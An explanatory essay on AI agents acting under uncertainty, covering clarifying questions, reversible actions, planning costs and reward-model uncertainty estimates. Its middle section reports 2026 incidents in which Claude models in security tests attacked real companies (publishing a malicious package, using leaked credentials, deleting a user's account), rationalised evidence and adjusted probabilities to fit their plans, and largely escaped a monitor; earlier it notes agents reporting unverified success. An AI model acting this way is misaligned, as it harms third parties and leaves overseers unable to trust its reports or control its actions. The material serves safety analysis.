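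Confidence in each step can also be misleading over a long task. Suppose the agent in the customer example is 99 per cent sure of carrying out each of 20 steps correctly. If the steps are independent, it has an 82 per cent chance of carrying out the whole plan correctly. But the plan has only a 70 per cent chance of being what the user wanted, so the chance of a good result is 57 per cent. *Uncertainty Decomposition* addresses this by recording doubt about the request separately from confidence in the action. Both ratings stay in the agent's history, with explanations, so the agent can use them in later steps.

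Recognizing a problem doesn't always change what an agent does. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort agents' failures into types. In 45 per cent of the failures classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, so a rule to ask whenever they stated a doubt would seldom have made them ask.

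*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found a similar gap in a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. When something outside its control blocked the work, the model handed the problem to a person in only 20 per cent of runs, and usually finished by reporting success it hadn't verified. The researchers then added a monitor to the scaffold. The monitor tracks failed attempts and shows them to the model when it decides what to do next.

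### The cost of questions, and the alternatives

Asking the user questions is the remedy with the best-measured benefits, but it takes up people's time. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was very busy. Over 300 trials, it asked the busy user 124 questions, and the answers raised its average progress by 16.7 percentage points. It asked the waiting user 266 questions, for a gain of 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions therefore helped less than half as much, per question, as the first 124.

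Many of the questions agents ask are unnecessary. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, 53 per cent of 609 questions were about something the user had already stated, and only 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had left out. On information-finding tasks, agents that asked about a missing requirement then met it in only 10 of 33 cases.

Claude Sonnet 4 avoided some needless questions in the Ambig-SWE tests by exploring the code first. It asked roughly four questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, but they got almost the same amount of information. *CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. Questions in the folder example are valuable for the same reason. With a limit of five questions, CONTRA balanced finding necessary questions against avoiding needless ones better than three other methods.

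Training can teach a model the same balance. Trinh and colleagues gave a model a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap in the instructions and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. They added a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. Even without that final reward, asking a question raised the expected reward if the question had more than a one-in-four chance of being relevant. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks.

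An agent can also check for ambiguity without interrupting the user, by drafting several plans and seeing whether they agree. If it sampled five plans for the customer request in proportion to its beliefs, all five would use the same definition of "inactive" only 17 per cent of the time. If it always wrote the most likely plan, the five would always agree, so comparing them would not reveal the ambiguity. Ren and colleagues tried a version with 20 differently worded prompts, which often worked well but took 20 times as much computation. In some situations, none of the 20 answers was correct.

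Preferring reversible steps helps even when the agent has no doubts. If it archives the customer records for a month instead of deleting them, the user can restore them after a wrong guess. Results from Ji and colleagues suggest that agents won't reliably do this unprompted, and the researchers propose that the operating system block destructive commands until someone confirms them. But someone who is asked too often and approves nearly everything may stop reading the requests. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of permission requests, though most of those requests may well be harmless.

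The easiest remedy is to record the assumption in the agent's notes: "Assumed that inactive means no order in 12 months. Not confirmed. Check before deleting anything." The agent can then send the monthly reports without interrupting the user, and ask what "inactive" means when the user requests the deletion. This depends on the model detecting its own assumption, which the GPT models in Trinh and colleagues' tests rarely did.

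## Claude models that treated the real internet as a simulation

An agent can also notice evidence against its assumption and explain it away. In 2026, several Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents. On 9 September, a longer investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth and revised the company's account of the first three.

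The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a piece of secret text, the "flag". Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, they had a live internet connection. The instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's released products.

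### Four incidents

Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. It took more than a thousand actions to get an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. All of them apparently belonged to security companies that check new software. One of these companies' systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

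An unreleased research model lost its target when the exercise shut that machine down after 24 hours. It searched for the target elsewhere, decided that the internet it had found was a replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped after it recognized that the company was real.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on the fictional company's system, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.

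The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command to end it didn't work. It then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other incident as serious.

In July, Anthropic said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By 31 August, Anthropic was also blaming motivated reasoning and recklessness (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, it withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, because its only evidence was what they had written in their reasoning. It still thinks a sealed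 test environment would have prevented all four incidents.

A model may attack a real company because it has wrongly concluded that the company is simulated, or it may suspect that the company is real and attack it anyway. More accurate probability estimates would correct the wrong conclusion, but they wouldn't help if the model's doubts had no effect on its actions.

### What a 5 per cent chance should have meant

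Anthropic replayed the recorded run up to a chosen point and inserted a question to find out how Mythos 5 would describe its situation. In one replay, at action 81 of 1,881, Anthropic asked for the probability that the target was real and belonged to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 answered 5 per cent. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, the model called its answer a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent at most, although it had received no new evidence.

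Suppose continuing brings a benefit B if the target is simulated and does harm H if it is real. With a 5 per cent chance that the target is real, the expected payoff is 0.95B − 0.05H, which is positive only if H is less than 19 times B. The limit is 49 times B at 2 per cent and 99 times B at 1 per cent.

The benefit was progress in one run of a test. The harm could include malicious code on strangers' computers and the theft of their data, which is surely more than 99 times as large as the benefit. Mythos 5 therefore had reason to stop even at the lower figure, without concluding that the internet was real.

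It did give one sensible reason for continuing. The next step was only to register a throwaway account, and it promised to stop if it met an identity check that looked real. A harmless step can be worth taking if the agent will learn more before doing anything dangerous. But in the original run, Mythos 5 published the package about 1,300 actions later without systematically testing whether the internet was real. If B is 1 and H is 100, continuing without a check averages −4.05 and stopping gives 0. A reliable check followed by the right choice averages 0.95, minus the effort of checking.

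Treating a 5 per cent chance as zero is certainty equivalence, but lowering the estimate to defend a plan is a different fault, because the model is fitting its probability to its action. This second fault was common. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56 per cent of cases it went back to saying that everything was certainly simulated, and in 7 per cent it stopped or scaled back its actions.

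### The same evidence, alone and in context

Anthropic next tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet. It showed each output that the model had received during the run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the conversation. These copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly judged only 1 per cent that way in its reasoning during the run.

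The two figures measure slightly different things. Anthropic asked the separate copies directly, while the model in the run made its remarks unprompted and didn't mention the matter for 27 per cent of its actions. But for 72 per cent it described what it saw as part of the simulation, so its silence explains only part of the gap.

The separate copies also lacked a good reason for suspicion. Designers make security exercises look realistic, and a perfect replica would produce the same outputs as the real internet. An output is evidence against a simulation only to the extent that a simulation is less likely than the real internet to produce it. But weak evidence adds up. If each of ten independent outputs is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, together they raise the probability of being on the real internet from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. Mythos 5 instead relied on its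 earlier conclusion to interpret each new output. When security scanners installed its package, for example, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

The model became less willing to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as the run went on. It did so in almost nine out of ten answers shortly after it settled on the plan to publish the package, in about 15 per cent by action 250, and in close to zero when it published the package around action 1,400. Part of the fall came when the scaffold first summarized the conversation, since a coding agent's summaries can leave out earlier doubts. But the share rose again to about 40 per cent after the second summary.

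The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Anthropic described its question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent. However carefully an agent weighs benefit against harm, its calculation is unreliable if the probability it uses depends on who it expects to read its answer.

### Doubt that did not change the action

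In another experiment, Anthropic restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package and edited the latest output to include signs of either the real internet or a simulation, such as genuine or fake certificate details. Anthropic then recorded what the model did over the next five turns, while another Claude model simulated the responses.

When Mythos 5 saw signs of the real internet, the share of reruns in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it took steps outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns, whichever signs it saw. Changing the signs also made no clear difference at an earlier point, when the model was only exploring.

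Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet worked. When Anthropic added one, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

Certainty equivalence could produce this pattern. Suppose the added signs raised the model's probability that the target was real from 5 to 40 per cent. If the model acted on the more likely case, it would mention its doubt and carry on, because a simulation would still be its best guess. If it also weighed the consequences, it would stop when the harm to a real target was more than 1.5 times the benefit of continuing in a simulation. Anthropic recorded whether the model mentioned the possibility that the target was real, but not what probability the model gave it, so the experiment can't rule out this explanation.

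Other results point to recklessness. In one rerun, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be looking at the real PyPI and was "proceeding regardless". In the original run, it noted five times in its reasoning that a step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, but none of these steps was itself harmful.

The results of a test with reminders are even harder to explain as acting on a best guess. Anthropic inserted a message telling the model to use only the systems named in its task. When the message came right before the model's next action, the model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns. It stopped in 55 per cent when one of its own turns came in between, and in 40 per cent when three did. Without a reminder it never stopped. The reminder was just as valid three turns later and contained no information about whether the internet was real, so a more accurate probability wouldn't have kept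 the reminder's effect from fading.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of those actions, the tools' output described something real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. This might indicate doubts that the model didn't write down. But the output of such tools can include made-up details, and Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence.

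### A model that acted on its conclusion

The research model investigated more thoroughly whether the internet was real, using about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) on tests after losing its target. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public resource was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast.

The model still read the evidence with a bias. In its reasoning, it classed 31 per cent of these observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw them one at a time classed 66 per cent that way. When Anthropic reran this stage, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75 per cent of the time. When asked afterwards whether its reasoning had been biased, it always agreed at least in part, and in 28 per cent of answers it changed its mind and said that the internet was real.

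In the July account, this model behaved best because it stopped on its own when it recognized a real company. But when Anthropic restarted the run from that moment and let it continue for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of reruns, which weakens that conclusion. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within another hundred actions 43 per cent of the time. If whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might have continued indefinitely.

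Anthropic then wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it at the same point:

| Opening of the model's reasoning | Reruns in which it stood down |
|---|---|
| States that the target is real | 100% |
| Neutral | 14% |
| States that the internet is simulated | 0% |

The research model acted on whatever conclusion it declared, unlike Mythos 5 when it saw more signs that its environment was real. This is a fairly pure form of certainty equivalence, but with a biased estimate. A correct estimate would have protected the company. The test doesn't show that the model would respond to moderate doubt, because the openings that changed its behaviour most expressed no doubt.

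A model that correctly concluded one target was real could still go on to attack another. When Anthropic replayed the model's tests and showed it only clear evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked those real targets, but it always began to look for others that might be simulated. In the original run it scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets. If a model mistakes only one real system in a thousand for a simulation, a search of that size will turn up about nine such mistakes. As with the optimizer's curse, searching through many options tends to pick out the ones the model is wrong about.

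### Real, but presumably permitted

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its reasoning described the website and its users as real. When Anthropic inserted questions at various points in the attack, 89 per cent of the model's answers described the company as real, and 75 per cent described the model as having permission. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that the company was helping with the exercise, because the two names matched and the site was reachable from the exercise's network.

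Asked how likely each explanation was, Opus 4.7 gave these average probabilities:

- 47 per cent that the organizers had arranged for a real company to take part
- 27 per cent that someone had built the site for the exercise
- 25 per cent that the company was real and had nothing to do with it

If there is a one-in-four chance that the target is an unrelated company, continuing the attack makes sense only if the harm would be less than three times the benefit. Deleting a stranger's account to find a flag is hard to defend by that standard. Opus 4.7 acted as if its most likely explanation were certain, much as the agent with the unlabeled folder did.

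In reruns of key moments, the model's reasoning also considered who owned the system or whether the model had permission only 1.5 per cent of the time. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always acknowledged that the permission did not.

Opus 4.7 changed its behaviour in response to evidence about permission, but not in response to further evidence that the site was real. It interacted with the real site in 69 per cent of unaltered reruns, and in 67 per cent when a registration record showing a long-established business was added. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read the site without changing anything. A direct prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero. For this model, a better estimate of whether it had permission would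 probably have prevented most of the damage, and it had the means to form one but never stopped to do so.

### An option to give up

None of these models had an easy way to abandon an impossible task. To test the effect of providing one, Anthropic changed the research model's instructions so that it could end the task with a command, without penalty, if a failure in the environment made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. The model then gave up in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In reruns that started later, when the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40 per cent of the time.

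This remedy changes the payoffs rather than the probabilities. In the earlier calculation, with a benefit of 1, a harm of 100 and a 5 per cent chance that the target is real, continuing scores −4.05 on average, which is worse than stopping if stopping scores 0. But if training has taught the model to treat an unfinished task as a loss of 10, continuing looks better even when the model's probabilities are accurate. Letting the model stop without penalty removes that reason to continue.

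The exit failed in the run by the early version of Opus 4.6, and the model tried to end its task eight times in all. It never called the internet simulated in its reasoning, but it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise at 87 per cent of steps. It considered that they might belong to someone unrelated at only 1 per cent. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, partly because the model tried to stop, though it has studied the run in less depth.

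In August, Anthropic also asked its testing partners to confirm that each exercise has a solution and to write limits as instructions rather than as claims. If a model relies on the claim "You do not have internet access" and the claim is false, it has reason to treat whatever it finds online as simulated. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the test environment is connected by mistake.

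Training may have made Mythos 5 less willing to accept failure. Anthropic had trained two versions of it. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where only accepting failure earned a reward. The other trained without those tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later comparison, it scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8.

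Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that guesses it is in one during training is usually right. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its environment was simulated, and its guess was correct. Being right so often in training can justify assigning a high probability to being in a simulation, but it doesn't justify acting as though that probability were 100 per cent.

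### Newer models and outside checks

Anthropic tested several models on a new exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. The internet in this exercise really was simulated. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system, in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In coding tasks that a model could finish only by probing the limits of its sandbox, the rates were 59 per cent for Mythos 5, 15 per cent for Opus 5 and 0 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

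Both newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had said that their surroundings were fake. They were right in this exercise, which makes the result hard to interpret. Their confidence was reasonable if the simulation was recognisably fake, but if it was convincing, they took the same risk as Mythos 5 and were right by luck. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates probably overstate how often such behaviour would occur in a fixed test.

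In replays of the original incidents from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to continue every time, Mythos 5.1 declined about 85 per cent of the time, and Mythos 5 itself declined about 23 per cent of the time. But in replays from the point where the research model had started attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never declined.

In its published principles, Anthropic advises Claude to behave as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test. This is a rule against certainty equivalence, but the suspicion still affects models' choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of such suspicion in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The post criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much the suspicion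 changes the model's behaviour.

A model's wrong conclusion can also mislead the software that monitors it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. A guard that blocks actions even when the chance of harm is small would therefore need to estimate that chance independently of the model.

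Anthropic has given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. By early December 2026, METR had not published its findings on the four incidents, though three of its other publications touch on Anthropic's models:

- Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, cites Anthropic's assessment and notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the models' reasoning and logs. Rein warns that later systems may tamper with such records.
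- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's August risk report.
- METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how far AI is speeding up the company's research.

Almost everything known about what the models said and did therefore comes from Anthropic, which built them. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outside researchers can at least check its interpretation of the most serious case.

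## What it costs to compute with uncertainty

Claude Mythos 5 needed only one line of arithmetic to work out that a 5 per cent chance of attacking a real company was too high. Averaging over a few possibilities usually takes that little computation. The amount rises steeply when an agent also has to work out what it will learn from each action and how it will use that knowledge later.

### Planning for everything the agent might learn

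Suppose a world has two states, and an agent can take either of two actions in each. If the agent knows how likely each action is to lead to each state, it can find the best ten-step plan by working backwards from the last step. At each step it updates one value for every pair of state and action, so it makes 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 updates.

If the agent has to learn those probabilities as it goes, the best action depends on everything that has happened so far. Each step has four possible outcomes, one for each combination of action and next state, so after ten steps there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes this example from Duff, whose approximate method from 2003 could plan 25 steps ahead, where an exact planner would face about a million billion histories. The number grows faster with more states. *Bayesian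 Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calculates that a world with 100 states passes a million possibilities within three steps, even without counting different actions.

Many histories give the agent the same information, because only the number of times each action led from one state to another matters, not the order. In the two-state world, the million histories reduce to 4,625 different sets of counts. This helps less in larger worlds. With ten states and four actions, the agent has to keep 400 counts, and the number of possible sets of counts is again enormous.

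Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed how much harder planning becomes when part of the state is hidden. If the agent can see everything, the time needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the problem's size, for example as its square or cube. If it can't, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A fast general method is therefore very unlikely to exist. They also showed that an agent with limited time and memory most likely couldn't follow the best policy, however much its designers had calculated in advance.

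An unknown reward or world model is a hidden part of the state that never changes. Planning with one is therefore a special case of planning with hidden state, and some special cases are easy to solve. For example, when an agent chooses repeatedly among independent slot machines, an exact method scores each machine separately and plays the one with the highest score.

Planning under uncertainty remains hard in general even if we accept a slightly worse plan. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that fast algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a plan even within a constant factor of the best. *Learning is planning* (2012) describes a weaker, often achievable goal of acting almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. That is good enough for a program learning a game, but not for an agent that could delete someone's only copy of their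 data on one of the remaining steps.

### Sampling futures instead of listing them

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, introduced the planner BAMCP. Before each simulation, BAMCP draws one world model from the posterior. It then simulates an episode in that model, trying promising actions more often, and records the rewards in a tree of actions and results. After many simulations, it takes the action that earned the most reward on average.

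BAMCP averages over many posterior draws before it acts, whereas posterior sampling acts on just one. Its simulated choices can depend on earlier simulated results, so it can value an action for the information it provides. It doesn't have to update its posterior during a simulation, because models that fit a series of results better reach that branch of the search tree more often, in exactly the proportions that updating would give. Guez and colleagues prove that BAMCP's choices approach the best possible ones as the number of simulations grows.

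The table compares BAMCP with BEB and with the better of two other Bayesian planners. BEB, which needs less computation, plans with the mean model and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. Each figure is the total reward a method earned with its best settings within the time limit.

| Problem | Time limit per step | BAMCP | BEB (mean model plus bonus) | Better of two others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
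| Double loop, 9 states | 0.25 s | 387.6 | 386.0 | 382.2 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 1 s | 72.9 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 1 s | 32.7 | 10.0 | 21.8 |
| Maze, 264 states | 1.5 s | 965.2 | 184.6 | 671.3 |

The mean model with a bonus did almost as well as BAMCP on the smallest problem, but earned less than a fifth as much in the maze. An older method, which rates each action by its estimated worth plus the value of learning its true worth, had scored 817.6 in the maze, but its planning time was not recorded.

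The maze runs lasted 20,000 steps, so a planner that used its full 1.5 seconds on every step would take more than eight hours. BAMCP samples only the parts of a world model that a simulation visits, which made it 35 times as fast in the maze as it would have been if it sampled whole models.

### Counting operations for reward models

The compute needed to score a chatbot's answers depends mostly on how many models process each one, because scoring doesn't involve a tree of future observations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a model uses about 2 operations per parameter for each token it processes, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as many operations as processing the token.

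At two operations per parameter per token, a reward model with 7 billion parameters needs 7 trillion operations to score a 500-token answer. Five such models need 35 trillion. A Bayesian last layer keeps a posterior over only the final layer's weights, so it needs just one pass through the model. It also needs, as Hahami and colleagues note, one multiplication by a square matrix as wide as that layer. With a width of 4,096, the multiplication adds about 34 million operations, or about 1/200,000 of the operations in the pass.

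Reward models account for only part of the work in reinforcement learning. Suppose all the models are the same size. For each parameter and token, a training step then takes:

- 2 operations to write the answer
- 2 to calculate its probability under the reference model, for the KL penalty
- 2 to score it with one reward model
- 6 to update the language model

Using five reward models raises the total from 12 to 20, an increase of two-thirds. PPO also trains a critic, a network that predicts the reward. An equally large critic would add about 8 to both totals, which would reduce the increase to 40 per cent.

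The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the text. This work adds less than 1 per cent to the total for a 500-token text and a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, according to Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula. It nearly triples the total for a text of 100,000 tokens, such as a coding agent's long history. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds a term for the work of choosing among all the words in the vocabulary. A reward model doesn't need that work because it produces only a score.

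Operation counts are also a poor guide to time and memory. A language model generates its 500 tokens one at a time, while a reward model can process them all at once, so five reward models may lengthen a training step by less than two-thirds. Memory can be the tighter limit. At two bytes per parameter, one of these reward models takes up 14 gigabytes and five take up 70.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

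Developers can save memory by giving one frozen model several low-rank adapters, which are small sets of trained changes to its weights. According to *Soft Specialists* (2026), the extra memory then depends on the number and size of the adapters, not the size of the whole model. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) compared 16 adapters with 16 full networks for classifying images. The adapters needed about a fourteenth of the parameters and a ninth of the memory, and ran more than five times as fast, but took about as long to train.

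Much of that speed probably came from running the adapters at the same time, since the full networks ran one after another. An adapter in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so each member of the ensemble still has to process the whole text. If the members share every layer except a small "head" at the end, the shared layers process the text only once.

| Method | Operations per answer | Memory for weights | Main weakness |
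|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 7 trillion | 14 GB | Gives no estimate of its uncertainty |
| Five full models | 35 trillion | 70 GB | Members can share errors |
| Five low-rank adapters | About 35 trillion | Just over 14 GB | Members can be too alike |
| Five heads on shared layers | Just over 7 trillion | Just over 14 GB | Ignores errors in the shared layers |
| Bayesian last layer | Just over 7 trillion | Just over 14 GB | Ignores errors in the shared layers |

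The methods that need less compute miss some of the uncertainty. If the shared layers represent a correct proof and a subtly wrong one in the same way, every head gives the two proofs equal scores, so the scores don't show that one is wrong. Adapters can change the earlier layers, but *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found the uncertainty estimates from adapters unsatisfactory. It suggests that the adapters were too similar, and adds a training term that makes them more different.

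*RewardUQ* (2026) compared small heads, adapters, a Bayesian last layer and dropout, which switches off random features and measures how much the score changes. It ranked methods higher for confident correct judgements and lower for confident wrong ones. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but both it and the small heads depended heavily on the underlying model. They did well on models that developers had already trained as reward models with about 26 million comparisons, while adapters and dropout did better on general-purpose models. The methods that add little compute therefore rely on the large amount of compute already used to train the underlying model. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) similarly attributes the poor performance of adapters alone in its tests to an underlying model that had never learned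 to predict rewards.

*RewardUQ* tested heads and last layers on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but tested adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion because those methods took too much computation. It measured only the quality of the estimates and didn't train a chatbot with them.

A method with few extra operations can still slow training. Ono and colleagues timed training steps with a 1-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Ordinary training took 7.54 seconds per step, and their own sign-robust method took 7.47 seconds. AdvPO, another last-layer method, took 10.93 seconds because its optimization is more complicated. Their ensemble of three smaller reward models took 7.48 seconds, but three full-sized models would need more compute.

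Sampling several plans is often the way for a coding agent to look for uncertainty with the least computation. Suppose the agent has a history of 50,000 tokens and each plan takes 500. If the software reads the history once and reuses the result, four extra plans add 2,000 tokens, or about 4 per cent. If it rereads the history for each plan, five plans take five times as many tokens as one.

### What a better decision is worth

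In 1982 John Birge defined the value of the stochastic solution, which measures what an agent gains from this extra work. It is the expected payoff of the best decision that allows for uncertainty, minus that of the decision that would be best if every unknown equalled its mean. The same subtraction works for best guesses other than the mean. For the agent that took an unlabeled folder to be scratch space, the value is 9.1 if it can't ask the owner and 9.9 if it can.

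This differs from the value of perfect information, which is the gain from learning the truth. Someone betting on a fair coin would gain a lot from knowing how it will land, but nothing from a more careful calculation.

The value of the stochastic solution varies enormously, even within one type of problem. It is zero for the linear systems with quadratic costs and known dynamics that Simon and Theil studied. It was about 24 for the controller that had to hit a target despite a very uncertain gain, but would have been 0.0001 if the estimate of the gain had been 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

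Guez and colleagues give an example where exact planning is slow and brings little benefit. An agent can take a sure reward of 0.5 or try a machine that gives 1 with an unknown probability, estimated at 47 per cent. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5 per cent. If the agent acts on the mean estimate, it takes the sure reward forever, for a total of 10. The best plan tries the machine first, in case the probability is higher than estimated, but is worth at most 10.09. The two options are so close in value that BAMCP needs many simulations to find the better one, and choosing the wrong one loses little reward.

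An agent usually can't calculate this value exactly without first solving the full planning problem, but it can find an upper limit. No plan does better on average than one made knowing the truth. So the agent can find the best plan for each hypothesis, average the payoffs these plans get when their hypotheses are true, and subtract the average payoff of its best-guess plan. For the folder, the limit is 0.9 − (−9.1) = 10, close to the true value of 9.9. With 100 hypotheses, this means solving about 100 ordinary planning problems, which is far less work than considering every possible history.

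### Computing more only when it could matter

If one plan is best under every hypothesis, this upper limit is zero and further calculation is pointless. An agent can therefore start with the method that needs the least computation and check whether the best action differs between plausible hypotheses. If it does, and a wrong choice would lead to a large loss, the agent can run more models, search further ahead or ask someone. It also has to allow for hypotheses it left out. If those have a total probability of one in a thousand and could each mean a loss of 10,000, they could add 10 to the expected loss, even when the same plan is best under all the others.

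Whether a check is worth its cost also depends on how often the system runs it. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion operations per second and costs 3 dollars an hour. Running four extra reward models on one answer then takes 0.07 seconds and costs about 0.006 cents. A similar check on a coding agent would pay for itself if it prevented 100 dollars' worth of damage once in 1.7 million uses. Running the four reward models on 100 million training answers would cost about 5,800 dollars, so a developer might reserve them for the doubtful answers.

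Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of selection in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model compares two answers at a time and estimates how far each pair is from its training data. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before it decides. The system ignores the other kind of uncertainty, where the answers are so close that people would disagree, because a stronger judge can do little to reduce it.

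The table shows results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known correct choices.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Time | Accuracy, random pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 107 s | 87.3% | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 245 s | 87.5% | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 540 s | 88.2% | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 609 s | 89.1% | 541 s |
| All | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 92.3% | 1,113 s |

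Sending the most uncertain 42.5 per cent of pairs to the judge gave 86 per cent of the possible improvement in 55 per cent of the time. Uncertain pairs took the judge longer than random ones, but the system still reached 89.2 per cent accuracy in 245 seconds, while random selection took 541 seconds to reach 89.1 per cent.

The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a chatbot. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, the chatbot's win rate was 28.1 per cent with the reward model alone. It rose to 29.8 per cent when the judge handled the most uncertain 18 per cent of comparisons, and to 28.5 per cent when the judge handled a similar number chosen at random.

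This router ignores the stakes. It would treat a doubtful comparison between two film summaries the same way as one between two doses of a medicine. A developer could lower the threshold for requests where a mistake would do more harm. CLEAT's 2026 results show that agents can also learn to ask people selectively. But the coding agents in Ji and colleagues' tests took almost no account of the possible damage, so developers may need to design the scaffold to account for the stakes.

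Selection also fails when the reward model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. Xu and colleagues ran a second test, RM-Bench, which includes easy comparisons and hard ones designed to expose a preference for style over content. Sending the most uncertain 44 per cent of pairs to the judge gave 94 per cent of the improvement from sending every pair on the easy comparisons, but only 60 per cent on the hard ones. Accuracy on the hard ones rose from 44.9 to 65.3 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent when the judge evaluated every pair. Many of the remaining errors were in pairs that the reward model didn't mark as uncertain. A developer could estimate how common such errors are by also sending the judge a small random sample of those pairs.
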